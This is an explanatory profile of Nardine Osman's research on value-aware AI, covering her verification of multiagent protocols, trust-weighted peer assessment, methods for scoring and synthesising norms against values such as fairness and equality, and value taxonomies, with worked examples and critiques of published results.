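# Nardine Osman on value-aware AI and norms built from human values

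## Who is Nardine Osman, and how did she come to work on human values?

Nardine Osman is a computer scientist who works on human values in artificial intelligence. She is a tenured scientist at the Artificial Intelligence Research Institute (IIIA) near Barcelona, which is part of the Spanish National Research Council (CSIC). On her home page, Osman (2024) describes her subject as value engineering, which means building systems that recognise and understand human values, abide by them, and explain behaviour in terms of them. In her project list, Osman (2025) lists herself as lead scientist of VALAWAI and coordinator of VAE, two large projects on the subject.

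Osman came to work on human values fairly late in her career. She trained in formal verification, which means proving that a system has a given property, and spent much of the following decade on trust between agents and on peer assessment. Parts of that earlier work reappear in her proposals about ethics.

### Multiagent systems, norms and values

A multiagent system is a set of software agents, people or both that act in a shared environment and affect one another, such as an online auction where people compete with bidding programs. A norm is a rule that permits, forbids or requires an action in such a system, or changes the action's result. For example, the auction house may require the winner to pay within two days. A value is an abstract idea of what is desirable, which people use to judge actions and states of the world. Someone who objects to a seller bidding on his own goods to raise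 the price is appealing to fairness, whether or not a norm forbids such bids.

The value alignment problem is how to get a machine to act in line with such values. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, attributes it to the way engineers specify goals. They give a machine a fixed objective that leaves out something people care about, and a capable machine pursues it at the expense of whatever is missing. His stock example is King Midas, who got the golden touch he asked for and could no longer eat. Russell's remedy is a machine that stays uncertain about what people want and learns it from their behaviour. Osman instead starts with values that people state, and uses norms to build them into the system. Osman and Sierra (2018), in *Responsible Technologies*, take their wording of the problem from a 2017 set of AI principles, under which designers should be able to assure that the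 "goals and behaviours" of highly autonomous systems align with human values. Carles Sierra is her colleague at IIIA and has co-authored work with her since at least 2012.

### Checking an interaction before joining it

Osman took her doctorate at the University of Edinburgh, where Dave Robertson supervised her. Her thesis, *Runtime Verification of Deontic and Trust Models in Multiagent Interactions* (2008), addressed the practical problem of how an agent in an open system should decide whether to take part in an interaction. Agents come and go in such systems, and an agent keeps meeting partners and procedures that are new to it. It can't consult its user every time.

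The procedures are interaction protocols, which specify who may send which message to whom, in what order and under what conditions. Some researchers verified the protocol alone. This can show that no run gets stuck, whoever takes part, but it reveals little about whether the protocol will work for a particular group. Others verified the agents' internal programs, meaning their beliefs, desires and intentions. That is very slow, and in an open system the owners usually keep those programs private. As a compromise, Osman has each agent disclose a short list of constraints, which she calls a deontic model, after deontic logic, the logic of permission, prohibition and obligation. When the agent has to decide, a program called a model checker examines the protocol and the lists together, searching the states the system can reach to see whether a stated property holds.

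The thesis mentions a buyer who cannot pay by credit card. Suppose this buyer meets a travel agency with the following protocol (a simplified one, made up for the purpose):

1. The agency quotes a price.
2. The buyer accepts or withdraws.
3. A buyer who accepts pays by credit card.
4. The agency issues the ticket.

The buyer wants to know whether any run of this protocol ends with a ticket. Without the buyer's constraint, one does. The buyer gets a quote, accepts it, pays and receives the ticket. The checker then adds the constraint, which rules out card payment, the only way forward from the state "accepted". No run now reaches the ticket, so the buyer does not take part. If another agency's protocol also allows a bank transfer, the buyer can still get from "accepted" to the ticket, and the check succeeds.

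The checker handles obligations and trust conditions in the same way. A buyer may insist on agencies that are obliged to refund cancelled trips, in which case the check fails if there is any run where the agency cancels and doesn't give a refund. Or the buyer may pay in advance only if it trusts the agency to deliver. The same protocol can then pass with one agency and fail with another, so the check has to happen at run time, once the partners are known. In *Dynamic Verification of Trust in Distributed Open Systems* (2007), Osman and Robertson noted that nobody had yet built a practical mechanism for testing trust specifications against models of interaction, and they offered their model checker as one. The check is reliable only if agents list their constraints completely and accurately.

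Sierra had supported Osman through the last months of writing, and she then joined his institute. One of its specialities was the electronic institution, a software environment in which participants take roles and communicate through fixed kinds of message. Each role determines which actions its holder can perform, when, and under what conditions. An electronic institution enforces its protocol during the interaction by blocking messages that break the rules, whereas Osman's checker warns an agent about a protocol in advance. Osman and her colleagues applied the idea to teaching in PRAISE, a European project for online music learners. Teachers laid out a lesson plan as a workflow of activities, such as uploading a recording or commenting on someone else's, and students followed it step by step.

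### Weighting one person's judgement by another's trust

A teacher with thousands of online students cannot mark all their work. The students can mark each other's work, but some of them are poor judges. In *Trust-Based Community Assessment*, Gutierrez, Osman and colleagues (2015) built COMAS, a program that estimates the mark the teacher would have given. It uses the marks students give each other and a measure of how far the teacher can trust each student as a marker.

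Trust here means similarity of judgement. Each assignment gets marks on n criteria, each between 0 and a maximum λ. For two people who have marked the same assignment, the similarity is

sim = 1 − (|m₁ − m′₁| + … + |mₙ − m′ₙ|) / (n × λ)

where m and m′ are their marks. The teacher's direct trust in a student is the average similarity over all the assignments both have marked. If they have none in common, the program looks for a chain of people who connect them, multiplies the trust values along it, and keeps the chain with the highest product. The suggested mark for an assignment is the weighted average of the students' marks, with each student's weight equal to the teacher's trust raised to a power ω.

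Gutierrez and colleagues give a small example with two criteria, each marked out of 10. The teacher gives exercise 1 a 5 on both criteria, and a student, Dave, gives it a 6 on both, so their similarity is 1 − 2/20 = 0.9. Dave then gives exercise 2 a 2 on both, while another student, Patricia, gives it an 8 on both, so the trust between them is 1 − 12/20 = 0.4. The teacher and Patricia have no assignment in common, so the teacher's trust in her is calculated through Dave, as 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36. The program's suggested mark for exercise 2 is (0.9 × 2 + 0.36 × 8) / (0.9 + 0.36), or 3.7 on each criterion, compared with a plain average of 5. With ω = 3, the setting used in the experiments, the mark falls to about 2.4 because Patricia's marks hardly count.

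But nobody has shown that Patricia is wrong about exercise 2. Her opinion counts for little because she disagreed once with Dave, whose opinion counts for a lot because he once agreed with the teacher about a different exercise. Gutierrez and colleagues acknowledge that trust based on a single shared assignment is less reliable, and suggest requiring a minimum number of shared assignments as a future improvement.

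They tried the program on two English classes at a state secondary school in L'Hospitalet, near Barcelona. The teacher marked 71 assignments, and about 30 students, aged 14, made 168 assessments of each other's work. They gave COMAS only four of the teacher's marks and used the rest to measure its error on a scale from 0 to 1. They compared it with collaborative filtering, the standard method behind shopping and music recommendations. Using all the student assessments, COMAS could mark 50.6 assignments on average over 50 runs, while collaborative filtering could mark 28.3. COMAS's error was 0.267, about 25% lower than collaborative filtering's 0.356.

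The second result depends on how the experimenters treated missing marks. Where a method could not produce a mark, they filled in half the maximum and counted these defaults towards the error. On the assignments each method did manage to mark, the errors were almost the same, at 0.1999 for COMAS and 0.1996 for collaborative filtering. The published averages imply that the defaults were off by roughly 0.45, so whichever method left fewer gaps was bound to look more accurate. The classroom data show that COMAS has wider coverage at about the same accuracy, which is still useful to a teacher who has marked four pieces of work out of 71.

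In a simulation with 100 students, COMAS was also more accurate once each student had made five assessments, with an error of 0.163 against 0.223 when the defaults were excluded. I would put little weight on this result because the published figures are inconsistent. COMAS had by then marked 99.6 assignments out of 100, so including the defaults should barely change its error, yet the reported error with defaults is 0.32.

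A year later, in *Personalised Automated Assessments*, Gutierrez, Osman and colleagues replaced the single trust value with a probability distribution over the differences between two people's marks. If a student always marks one point below the teacher, COMAS trusts him less, even though his marks predict the teacher's perfectly. The newer model learns the habit and corrects for it. Both programs use one person's judgement as the standard, which is reasonable for homework, but a community deciding on its own rules has no one in the teacher's role.

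### "Responsible Technologies" and the turn to ethics

In 2018 Osman and Sierra set out a plan for technology whose users decide together how it should behave. They thought existing systems already raised ethical questions, though much of the debate on AI risk at the time concerned future general intelligence. They used a comparison from the computer scientist Dan Weld between the Go program AlphaGo and Knight Capital's trading program, which was far less intelligent but lost $440 million in forty-five minutes.

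Their central idea is that norms connect values to behaviour. Values are too abstract to run on a computer, but norms govern what people and programs do, and what they do either respects the values or doesn't. Osman and Sierra call a community's needs, values and norms together its "ethical code", and they describe a cycle through which the code would pass. Imagine neighbours who lend each other tools through an app:

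1. The members discuss their rules in ordinary language, with arguments about the values at stake, and agree that borrowers must return a tool within a week.
2. Software translates the sentence into formal logic, here an obligation with a deadline, and looks for conflicts with the norms already in force.
3. The app's code changes to match, so that it refuses a new loan to anyone with an overdue tool, and a model checker verifies that the new code satisfies the formal version.
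4. The app enforces the code while people use it. It cannot make anyone carry a drill next door, so for norms of that kind it applies a penalty the members have chosen, such as a lower trust score.

For the verification step, Osman and Sierra single out the model checker she had developed with Robertson at Edinburgh, because it is efficient enough to work at run time. They also return to trust, as a possible way to weight members' arguments and votes.

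Osman and Sierra named the approach "ethics by construction" and contrasted it with value-sensitive design, an established method in which designers consider the values of the people a technology affects. Designers remain intermediaries in that method, whereas Osman and Sierra wanted users to have a direct say for as long as the technology was in use.

This was a position paper that used uHelp, a mutual-help app they had tested with single parents in Barcelona, as an example. They had not built the cycle, and they acknowledged obstacles to it. Full automation after the members' agreement might work only in particular domains, since somebody has to decide what happens when verification fails. Some values, such as the protection of minorities, might have to be exempt from voting. People would hold legislative power and the machine would hold executive and judicial power, an arrangement they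 said needed careful assessment. They also found almost no earlier work to build on for specifying values, which they called "uncharted territory".

Two modest grants supported the work. Osman was principal investigator of CIMBVAL (2018 to 2020), which concerned values in the coordination of social networks that mix people and software. She also co-led AppPhil (2018 to 2021), which used applied philosophy in the design of social network apps. Osman puts the grants at €89,298 and €86,238 respectively.

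### WeNet, the "Internet of Us"

WeNet, a European project that ran from January 2019 to June 2023, let Osman study communities and their rules on a larger scale. She was the principal investigator at her institute. The project aimed to build a platform that uses people's differences to connect them. *The Theory, Practice, and Ethical Challenges of Designing a Diversity-Aware Platform* (Schelenz, Bison et al., 2022), written by members of the project's design team, defines diversity as differences in social practices, meaning what people routinely do and know how to do. For example, the platform should connect a first-year sociology student who struggles with statistics to someone who is good at it and, preferably, can also teach it. In the team's view, ordinary social networks tend to push people towards others who resemble them.

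University students were the first users. *Diversity by Design* (2021) describes a chatbot through which they could ask other users for help across geographic, social and cultural backgrounds. The consortium planned to reach 10,000 participants at 18 pilot sites, according to Service Design Lab's *About the Project*. Neither source is evidence that the platform improved students' lives, because the second gives planning figures and Schelenz and colleagues deal with design and data collection.

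Osman's own work in these years was on the norms. In *Empowering Users in Online Open Communities* (2021), Osman, Chenu-Abente and colleagues propose an architecture for communities that strangers can join. One of her co-authors, Fausto Giunchiglia of the University of Trento, also worked on WeNet's design. In the architecture, every person and every community has a profile made up of data and norms, and the norms are if-then rules. For example, "Never bother me when I am napping" becomes a rule with napping as its condition and silence as its consequence. A community might have a norm against members who always ask for help and never offer it.

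When individual and community norms clash, Osman and colleagues give priority to the community's norms within the community and to the individual's norms on that person's own device. In their example, a community forbids discrimination against women. A member's rule excluding women from an activity has no force there, but he may set his own phone to suppress every request from a woman.

This protects individual control, but if enough members set their phones that way, women in the community will find fewer helpers than men, even though nobody has broken a community norm. The precedence rule determines whose norm applies in each place, but it doesn't measure how fair the community is when all those norms operate together.

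## How can one measure whether a rule serves a value, and find better rules?

A community that wants to check whether its norms promote a value such as fairness needs a way to score them. Sierra, Osman and colleagues (2021) proposed such a score in *Value alignment*, which dates from 2019. Colleagues at the institute later used the score to search for better norms.

They chose to score norms because, as Osman and Sierra had said in 2018, norms connect values to behaviour. *Synthesis and Properties of Optimally Value-Aligned Normative Systems* (Montes and Sierra, 2022) adds a practical reason. Designers can also build values into the agents' own reasoning, which makes decisions easy to explain, but they need complete access to the agents to do so, and a platform's host often lacks it. An auction house, for example, can't rewrite its customers' bidding programs, but it can change the auction's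 rules, and online it can often make a forbidden action impossible.

### Scoring a norm

Sierra and colleagues describe the world as a set of states, with actions that lead from one state to another. A value, for a given agent, is a preference between states. It assigns each pair of states a number from −1 to 1, which is positive if the second state is better than the first according to that value. A norm changes which states actions lead to. Under a 20% income tax, for example, payday adds 80% of a worker's salary to their money instead of all of it.

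To score a norm, a program applies it to the world, samples some paths (sequences of steps from state to state) and averages the preferences:

alignment = (sum of the preferences over every step of every path) / (x × l)

where x is the number of paths and l is the number of steps in each. A positive result means that the norm tends to move the world towards states the agent prefers. Every step counts equally here, although Sierra and colleagues suggest that one might give more weight to likely paths or to the distant future.

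In this model, each person has their own preferences, so a norm's score can differ from person to person. Scoring a norm for a group and several values requires combining the individual scores, and the order can change the result. Suppose Ana's preferences for a change are 1 for privacy and −1 for security, and Ben's are the reverse. Taking each person's lower number and then averaging across people gives −1, while averaging across people for each value and then taking the lower average gives 0. Sierra and colleagues point out that averaging at both steps avoids this problem, but averages let a large gain in one value make up for a large loss in another.

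### Taxing the prisoner's dilemma

Sierra and colleagues use a repeated prisoner's dilemma as their example. In each round, two players choose to cooperate or defect. They get 6 each if both cooperate and 3 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 9 and the other player gets nothing. The state is the pair of running totals (x, y). The researchers compare three norms: no tax, a flat tax of one third, and an incremental tax that takes nothing from a gain of 0 or 3, takes 3 from a gain of 6, and takes 5 from a gain of 9.

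The value is equality. In its strictest reading, a player prefers states with a smaller gap relative to the richer player's total:

preference = |x − y| / max(x, y) − |x′ − y′| / max(x′, y′)

where x′ and y′ are the new totals. Suppose both players cooperate in round 1, and only the second defects in round 2.

| Norm | After round 1 | After round 2 | Preference for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tax | (6, 6) | (6, 15) | 0 − 9/15 = −0.6 |
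| Flat tax | (4, 4) | (4, 10) | 0 − 6/10 = −0.6 |
| Incremental tax | (3, 3) | (3, 7) | 0 − 4/7 ≈ −0.57 |

The flat tax makes no difference because it shrinks both totals in the same proportion, and the formula only compares proportions. The incremental tax helps slightly, since it takes a larger share of the 9 than of the 6.

Sierra and colleagues also define three weaker readings of equality, the last of which is plain self-interest. Here are the scores for the same second round, without tax, from each player's point of view:

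| What the player prefers | First player | Second player |
|---|---|---|
| More equal totals | −0.6 | −0.6 |
| More equal totals, if own gain is no lower | 0 | 0.24 |
| Higher own gain, if equality is no lower | −0.3 | 0.3 |
| Higher own gain, regardless of equality | 0 | 0.6 |

So the score depends heavily on whose preferences go into it. Osman and d'Inverno (2023), in *A Computational Framework for Human Values*, later added a notation for what one agent believes another's values to be, so that the agent could also judge behaviour by its understanding of those values. The table also shows that both middle formulas give the second player a positive score in round 2, although their descriptions rule this out because equality fell sharply.

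For the main experiment, Sierra and colleagues sampled 20,000 games of ten rounds. Usually one player repeated the same move while the other chose at random. In these games, the incremental tax always came first under the strict reading. Under the two middle readings, the norms tied unless the second player always defected, in which case the incremental tax came first. For a selfish player, having no tax came first or tied for first. When both players chose at random, the paper reports a tie under every reading.

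That last tie does not follow from the strict formula. Random players are equal on average but rarely finish a particular game equal. If two of them start with nothing, the gap after ten rounds averages about 28% of the richer player's total without tax and about 23% with the incremental tax. When the first player always cooperates, the figures are about 59% and 56%. The tax makes a smaller difference in that case, yet the paper reports a win for it.

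The strict formula also ignores everything between the start and end of a game. Each step subtracts the new gap from the old one, so the total is just the first gap minus the last. A game with nine very unequal rounds and an equal tenth scores the same as one with ten equal rounds. If the players start out equal, no norm can score above zero, so the formula can rank norms but can't show that any of them promotes equality.

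### Searching for better norms

The measure evaluates norms that somebody has already written. Montes and Sierra (2021), in *Value-Guided Synthesis of Parametric Normative Systems*, used it for norm synthesis, the automatic search for norms that best promote chosen values. Osman co-wrote the underlying measure and has published other work with Nieves Montes, but she is not an author of this paper or of the longer 2022 version. The method has four steps, which they illustrate with an invented society that collects taxes:

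1. Choose the variables that describe the society. There are 200 agents, each with a starting wealth between 0 and 100, ranked into five wealth groups of 40. Ten of the agents always try to evade tax.
2. Write norms with adjustable numbers. The first norm sets a tax rate for each group. The second sets each group's share of the common fund, which grows by 5% before the society pays it out. The third sets the chance of catching an evader, up to 50%, and the fourth sets the fine. That makes twelve numbers.
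3. Define each value as a function of the state. Equality is 1 − 2G, where G is the Gini index, a standard measure of inequality that runs from 0 (everyone has the same) to 1. Fairness is 2p − 1, where p is the proportion of evaders in the poorest group.
4. Search for the numbers that give the highest score, once for each value.

Montes and Sierra searched with a genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of candidate solutions and repeatedly combines the best. They averaged each candidate's score over 500 simulated runs of ten rounds. Unlike the original measure, theirs scored only the final state of each run, and scored it as an outside examiner such as a tax authority would, without asking the agents for their preferences. They note that the search would also work with the original measure.

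Besides the two separate searches, the 2022 paper reports two that aim at both values. One maximises a score based on multiplying equality by fairness, and the other maximises whichever of the two is lower.

| Norms chosen for | Equality | Fairness | Chance of catching an evader | Fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No taxes or fines | 0.34 | −0.59 | 0% | 0% |
| Equality | 0.95 | −0.28 | 44% | 61% |
| Fairness | 0.60 | 0.93 | 45% | 56% |
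| The aggregate of both | 0.71 | 0.88 | 31% | 77% |
| The lower of the two | 0.74 | 0.74 | 45% | 85% |

The norms for equality nearly eliminate inequality among the 200 people, as measured by the Gini index. Most of the ten evaders still end up as the richest people in the society, but they are too few to affect the index much.

The norms for fairness are stranger. They tax the second-richest group at 72% and the richest, where undetected evaders tend to be, at 66%, and give the largest share of the fund to the middle group. The poorest group pays only 1% but gets only 2% of the fund, so everyone in it stays there, including evaders who fall into it. The group has 40 members and the society has only ten evaders, so at least 30 of the people stuck there are honest. Montes and Sierra acknowledge the harm to law-abiding agents. Few people would call this tax code fair, but it scores 0.93 because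 the formula for fairness depends only on which wealth groups the evaders are in.

### Which norms do the work, and which values conflict

To help designers understand such results, Montes and Sierra borrowed the Shapley value from game theory, where it divides a team's winnings among its members, and applied it to a set of norms. A norm's Shapley value is the alignment it adds to the norms already in place, averaged over every order in which the norms could be added. Norms not yet added have baseline settings that leave the society as it was, such as a tax rate of zero.

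Suppose, with invented numbers, that catching evaders adds 0.2 by itself, fines add nothing by themselves because nobody is caught, and the two together add 0.6. If catching is added first, it contributes 0.2 and fines contribute the other 0.4. If fines are added first, they contribute 0 and catching contributes 0.6. Averaged over the two orders, catching contributes 0.4 and fines contribute 0.2, which add up to the full 0.6.

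In the tax society, tax collection accounts for 0.50 of the 0.61 improvement in equality, and the other three norms add little. For fairness, redistribution (0.45), detection (0.46) and fines (0.42) matter about equally, and tax collection adds 0.19. Under the norms for the aggregate score, tax collection gets 0.00, but this may be an average of gains and losses that cancel, since Montes and Sierra found that adding a norm to that system can lower its alignment as well as raise it.

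They call two values compatible to degree d under a set of norms if both score at least d. The degree is −0.28 under the norms for equality and 0.60 under those for fairness, so pursuing fairness harms equality less than pursuing equality harms fairness. The best compromise the search found, in the last row of the table, reaches 0.74. It treats the two values as equally important, which is the designer's choice and can't be justified by the search.

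Others have addressed the disagreement between people that this version leaves out. Riad, de Carvalho and Golpayegani (2023), in *Multi-Value Alignment in Normative Multi-Agent System*, gave the groups in the tax society different aims. The richest, for instance, want a larger share of total wealth, and the poorest want a low tax rate. Their program finds a range of norms for which no aim can be served better without serving another worse, and the agents then vote among them. Ajmeri, De Vos and colleagues add that a community's members and their values change, so norms that fit it today may need revising later.

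### When people respond to the rules

A good tax or fine usually works partly by changing what people do. In the prisoner's dilemma example, the players move at random or always make the same move, so no norm can influence their choices. Sierra and colleagues say they left strategy aside for simplicity.

Whether the players are selfish makes a large difference. Without tax, a selfish player does better by defecting whatever the other does, getting 9 instead of 6 if the other cooperates and 3 instead of 0 if the other defects. Defection is still better under the flat tax (6 against 4, and 2 against 0) and the incremental tax (4 against 3, and 3 against 0). Two selfish players would therefore defect throughout a ten-round game, their totals would stay equal, and all three norms would tie on strict equality. The incremental tax would also remove any benefit from cooperating, since mutual cooperation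 and mutual defection would both leave each player with 3 after tax.

The tax society has the same limitation. Its evaders try to evade tax no matter how large the fine is, so a fine can take their money but can't deter them. Montes and Sierra chose this behaviour to keep the example simple, and they expect the best norms to depend on how the agents reason.

Montes, Osman and Sierra bring choice into the analysis in *A Computational Model of Ostrom's Institutional Analysis and Development Framework* (2023), which summarizes their 2022 article. Elinor Ostrom studied how communities manage shared resources such as fisheries, and her framework sets out the elements of any social interaction. In their model, a community describes its members, surroundings and rules in a logical language. The rules determine who may take part, what roles they have, what each role may do and what results from their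 actions. New rules override the defaults because they have higher priority.

A program turns the description into a game tree, which contains every possible sequence of moves. It then works backwards from the last round. For each round, it finds an equilibrium, meaning a set of choices where no player can gain by changing only their own choice, and replaces the round with its expected payoffs. The result is a prediction of how likely each outcome is, which the community can score by any standard it likes. People can then change a rule and see how the prediction changes.

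Their example, adapted from Ostrom, has two fishers and two fishing spots. If both go to the same spot, each decides whether to stay or leave, and if they make the same choice they meet again and fight. The stronger fisher is more likely to win. Montes (2021), in *A Computational Model of the Institutional Analysis and Development Framework*, gives the payoffs: 10 for the better spot, 5 for the other, −6 for losing a fight and −2 for moving between spots. The predictions for the three sets of rules are:

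- With the default rules, about 50% of outcomes are violent.
- If the first to arrive has the right to the spot, violence disappears, but both fishers still race for the better spot. The loser moves to the other one and gets 5 − 2 = 3, while someone who goes there directly gets 5. On these payoffs it is worth racing for anyone with more than a 2 in 7 chance of winning.
- If a randomly chosen fisher may announce a spot and has the right to it by going straight there, the race disappears too. The announcer names the better spot and keeps to it. The other fisher would get 3 by contesting it and 5 by going elsewhere, so goes elsewhere.

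The figure for violence depends on which equilibrium the program picks. In one equilibrium for two equally strong fishers, each chooses at random, heading for the better spot about 75% of the time, and 51% of outcomes are fights. But the default rules also allow an equilibrium in which one fisher always takes the better spot, the other always takes the worse one, and they never fight. The prediction of 50% therefore holds only if the fishers have no custom about who goes where. The announcement rule gives them one, and it chooses the announcer at random, so both have an equal chance of getting the better spot.

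### Outcomes or actions?

All these methods evaluate a norm by its outcomes. In *Encoding Ethics to Compute Value-Aligned Norms* (2023), Serramia, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues, some of whom work at Osman's institute, instead evaluate it by the action it regulates. In their model, a value gives each action two scores from −1 to 1, one for doing it and one for not doing it. A norm that permits or requires a good action promotes the value, and one that forbids it demotes the value. The decision maker supplies candidate norms, and a program selects the best-aligned set that contains no conflicts or redundancies. They tested this on answers to the European Values Study, a large survey of attitudes. The norms selected for Sweden permitted every action in the test, and those for Albania prohibited them all.

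Montes and Sierra had criticized earlier work by Serramia's group for taking the link between norm and value as given, "without further justification". In their view, only a norm's results can show whether it supports a value. The 2023 paper partly answers this by deriving the link from judgements about actions, for which a survey can provide evidence. Montes and Sierra described the earlier approach as deontological (based on duties), whereas Serramia and colleagues call their own "inherently utilitarian".

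The tax society shows what judging rules by actions can miss. Someone who thinks evasion is wrong will readily conclude that detection and fines promote fairness. But redistribution contributed just as much to the fairness score, which would be hard to discover by asking whether paying out a common fund is a good action. However, the simulation is useful only if its agents behave realistically, and the agents in this one don't.

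Judging by outcomes can also miss lies, because a lie may leave everyone's money and safety unchanged. Osman and d'Inverno address this in a general remark about their model, without mentioning Serramia. The conditions a computer checks can apply to actions as well as outcomes, so a community can specify that lying is never acceptable. If the description of each state includes a record of lies told, the alignment measure can count them against a norm. Someone still has to decide beforehand that lying is wrong and how much it should count, which is the kind of input Montes and Sierra objected to.

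## How can the meaning of a value be written down for a computer?

Before a program can score a norm for fairness, somebody has to define fairness for it. Osman and Mark d'Inverno, a computer scientist at Goldsmiths in London, thought earlier work had done this poorly. Some systems used values only as labels. They might tag a tweet with "fairness", or record that a norm promotes fairness, without recording what fairness consists of. Others, including the 2019 alignment measure, expressed a value as a goal or a preference between states, which leaves out how it relates to other values. In a paper for AAMAS 2024, the main conference on multiagent systems, Osman and d'Inverno proposed a value taxonomy, a structure that records a value's meaning, its importance and its links to other values. *Modelling Human Values for AI Reasoning* (Osman and d'Inverno, 2024) gives a longer account.

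### What the model takes from psychology

Their main source is the social psychologist Shalom Schwartz, whose theory names ten basic values, such as security, power and benevolence, that people recognise across cultures. *An Overview of the Schwartz Theory of Basic Values* (Schwartz, 2012) cites findings from 82 countries. Individuals differ substantially in which values they put first, but the average rankings within most social groups are similar.

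Schwartz and Wolfgang Bilsky had earlier listed five features that most definitions of values share. Values are concepts or beliefs, they concern desirable outcomes or behaviour, they guide choices, some matter more than others, and they hold across situations. Osman and d'Inverno build most of this into their model but reject the last feature. They let the meaning of a value vary with context and over time, and they don't limit communities to a fixed list of values. Here they follow van de Poel, who argued in *Design for value change* (2018) that designers had paid little attention to how values change while a technology is in use.

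Their evidence for this comes from fieldwork, mostly with the mutual-help app uHelp. It doesn't really conflict with Schwartz's evidence, because two communities can both rate benevolence above power and still disagree about what counts as fair when people ask each other for help.

The model also leaves out the feelings people have about their values. Schwartz, in *Understanding values*, describes values as beliefs "linked inextricably to affect", but Osman and d'Inverno leave this link to future work.

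### From a word to a condition

uHelp's first community was a group of single mothers in Barcelona. They wanted to avoid greedy members who kept asking for help and never offered any, so for them fairness meant balanced give and take. Osman and her colleagues later discussed the app with a group supporting older people, who should feel free to ask without volunteering in return. For this group, fairness meant dividing the work evenly among the volunteers.

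A value taxonomy can hold both meanings. It has four parts:

1. Label nodes name abstract ideas, such as fairness or reciprocity.
2. Property nodes state conditions that a computer can check, such as a limit on how unevenly the volunteers share the work.
3. Edges lead from a general idea to a more specific one. A node can have several parents (equal treatment belongs under both social justice and equality), but no path may lead back to its own start. Property nodes are always end points.
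4. Each node can have an importance, here from −1 (opposed to it) through 0 (indifferent) to 1 (of the utmost importance).

The taxonomy for fairness in uHelp looks like this:

- Fairness
  - Reciprocity
    - Balanced give and take
      - p₁: requests for help are in proportion to offers of help
      - p₂: requests are in proportion to the times others chose the member to help
  - Fair treatment
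    - Balanced division of labour
      - p₃: the volunteers have roughly equal numbers of tasks
    - Fair reward (no condition yet)

The two versions of give and take illustrate how a meaning might develop. Osman and d'Inverno imagine a community that starts with p₂ and finds that some volunteers are never chosen, so the app stops them from asking for help even though they were willing to give it. The community therefore adds p₁, which counts offers.

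### Importance and coherence

Few people will rate every node, so the program has to work out the missing ratings. Osman and d'Inverno require the ratings to be coherent, which means that a parent's importance must be an aggregate of its children's. The aggregate has to meet three conditions:

- Symmetry: the order of the children makes no difference.
- Idempotence: if all the children have the same importance, the parent has it too.
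- Monotonicity: raising a child's importance never lowers the parent's.

The last two conditions keep the parent's importance between the lowest and highest importance of its children. Suppose the children have importances of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9. If all three were at 0.2, the parent would also be at 0.2, by idempotence. Since none of the children is actually below 0.2, the parent can't be either, by monotonicity. The same argument with 0.9 gives the upper limit. Osman and d'Inverno use the simple average, about 0.53 here, and point out that Schwartz also averages when he rates a group of values.

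Averaging can lower a value's importance when a taxonomy grows. If fairness has one child with an importance of 0.9, fairness is also at 0.9. Adding a second child at 0.1 lowers fairness to 0.5, although nobody cares any less about the first. Using the highest child's importance instead would avoid this. It also meets all three conditions, so the conditions don't determine which aggregate to use.

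The longer paper includes an algorithm for filling in missing ratings. It calculates a parent's rating by averaging its children's ratings, or a missing child's rating by subtraction. Suppose a parent is rated 0.9 and one of its two children is rated 0.2. The other child would need a rating of 2 × 0.9 − 0.2 = 1.6, which is off the scale, so no coherent rating exists. The algorithm as printed assigns 1.6 anyway, because it checks for incoherence only where all the children already have ratings.

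### One taxonomy, several communities

A community adapts the general taxonomy to its own context by changing the importances. The nodes and edges stay the same, and a zero switches a node off. If the community needs a new idea, it adds it to the general taxonomy first, where other communities can find it. In the papers' illustration, the single mothers come across the even division of work this way and adopt it alongside give and take:

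| Community | p₁ (offers) | p₂ (times chosen) | p₃ (even division) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supporting older people | 0 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Single mothers, after revision | 0.8 | 0 | 0.7 |

The two communities began with different ideas of what fairness means. The taxonomy represents this as a difference in the weight they give to the same three conditions. This resembles Schwartz's approach, which also keeps the structure of values fixed and lets their importance vary, but Osman and d'Inverno's general taxonomy can grow.

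The program can hide branches that lead only to zeros, to make a large taxonomy easier to read. Osman and d'Inverno call this step optional, but the numbers depend on it. They say that fairness inherits the 0.9 of p₃ in the older people's community, which is true only if the reciprocity branch is hidden first. If that branch stays, with an importance of 0, fairness gets the average of 0 and 0.9, which is 0.45. The algorithms in the longer paper calculate the averages before they hide any branches.

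Every taxonomy also has a holder, which may be one person or a collective such as a hospital or an online community. A collective's taxonomy describes the values of the group as a whole, and individual members may disagree with it.

### Scoring behaviour

Once a community has its taxonomy, a program can score behaviour against it:

alignment = (I₁ × s₁ + … + Iₙ × sₙ) / n

where n is the number of property nodes, I is the importance of each and s is the degree to which the behaviour satisfies it. Osman and d'Inverno give the example of a mutual-aid community that rates p₁ at 1 and p₃ at 0.5. Its incentives to volunteer satisfy p₁ to a mediocre 0.5, and its norms for spreading tasks satisfy p₃ to 0.9. The alignment is (1 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9) / 2 = 0.475.

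Although the scale runs from −1 to 1, a community that satisfied both conditions perfectly would score only (1 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.75, because the formula divides by the number of properties and not by their total importance. This makes the community's actual score seem more mediocre than it is. Dividing by the total importance, 1.5, would give 0.63 for the actual behaviour and 1 for perfect behaviour.

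The printed version is defensible if a program adds up scores for many values, because a value the community hardly cares about should contribute little. But the score is a misleading measure of how fair a community is by its own standards. A community that rates the two conditions at 0.2 and 0.1 would score only 0.15 even if it satisfied both completely.

The hidden branches also affect this score. The taxonomy has a third property, p₂, which this community has set to zero. It is still a node under the formal definition, and counting it would make the score 0.95 / 3, or about 0.32. The published 0.475 is correct only if the program removes p₂ first.

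### A condition that rewards the wrong people

The satisfaction figures in that example are assumptions, but both papers also explain how to calculate them. For p₁, they take R, the number of requests divided by the number of offers, and state the condition as R > 1. The degree of satisfaction is then

s = (R − 1) / (max R − 1) if R > 1, and s = R − 1 otherwise

where max R is the highest ratio the engineers allow for. Suppose they set it at 5. A member who asks for help ten times and offers it twice has R = 5 and gets the top score of 1. A member who asks twice and offers ten times has R = 0.2 and gets −0.8.

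This is the reverse of what the single mothers wanted. It also contradicts the text of both papers, which describe fairness as not asking for more help than one volunteers and give "more offers than requests" as an example of a property. Osman and d'Inverno print the same condition and formula in the longer paper, where they also state that a larger ratio means higher satisfaction. They left the condition and formula unchanged in a version of the conference paper dated February 2026.

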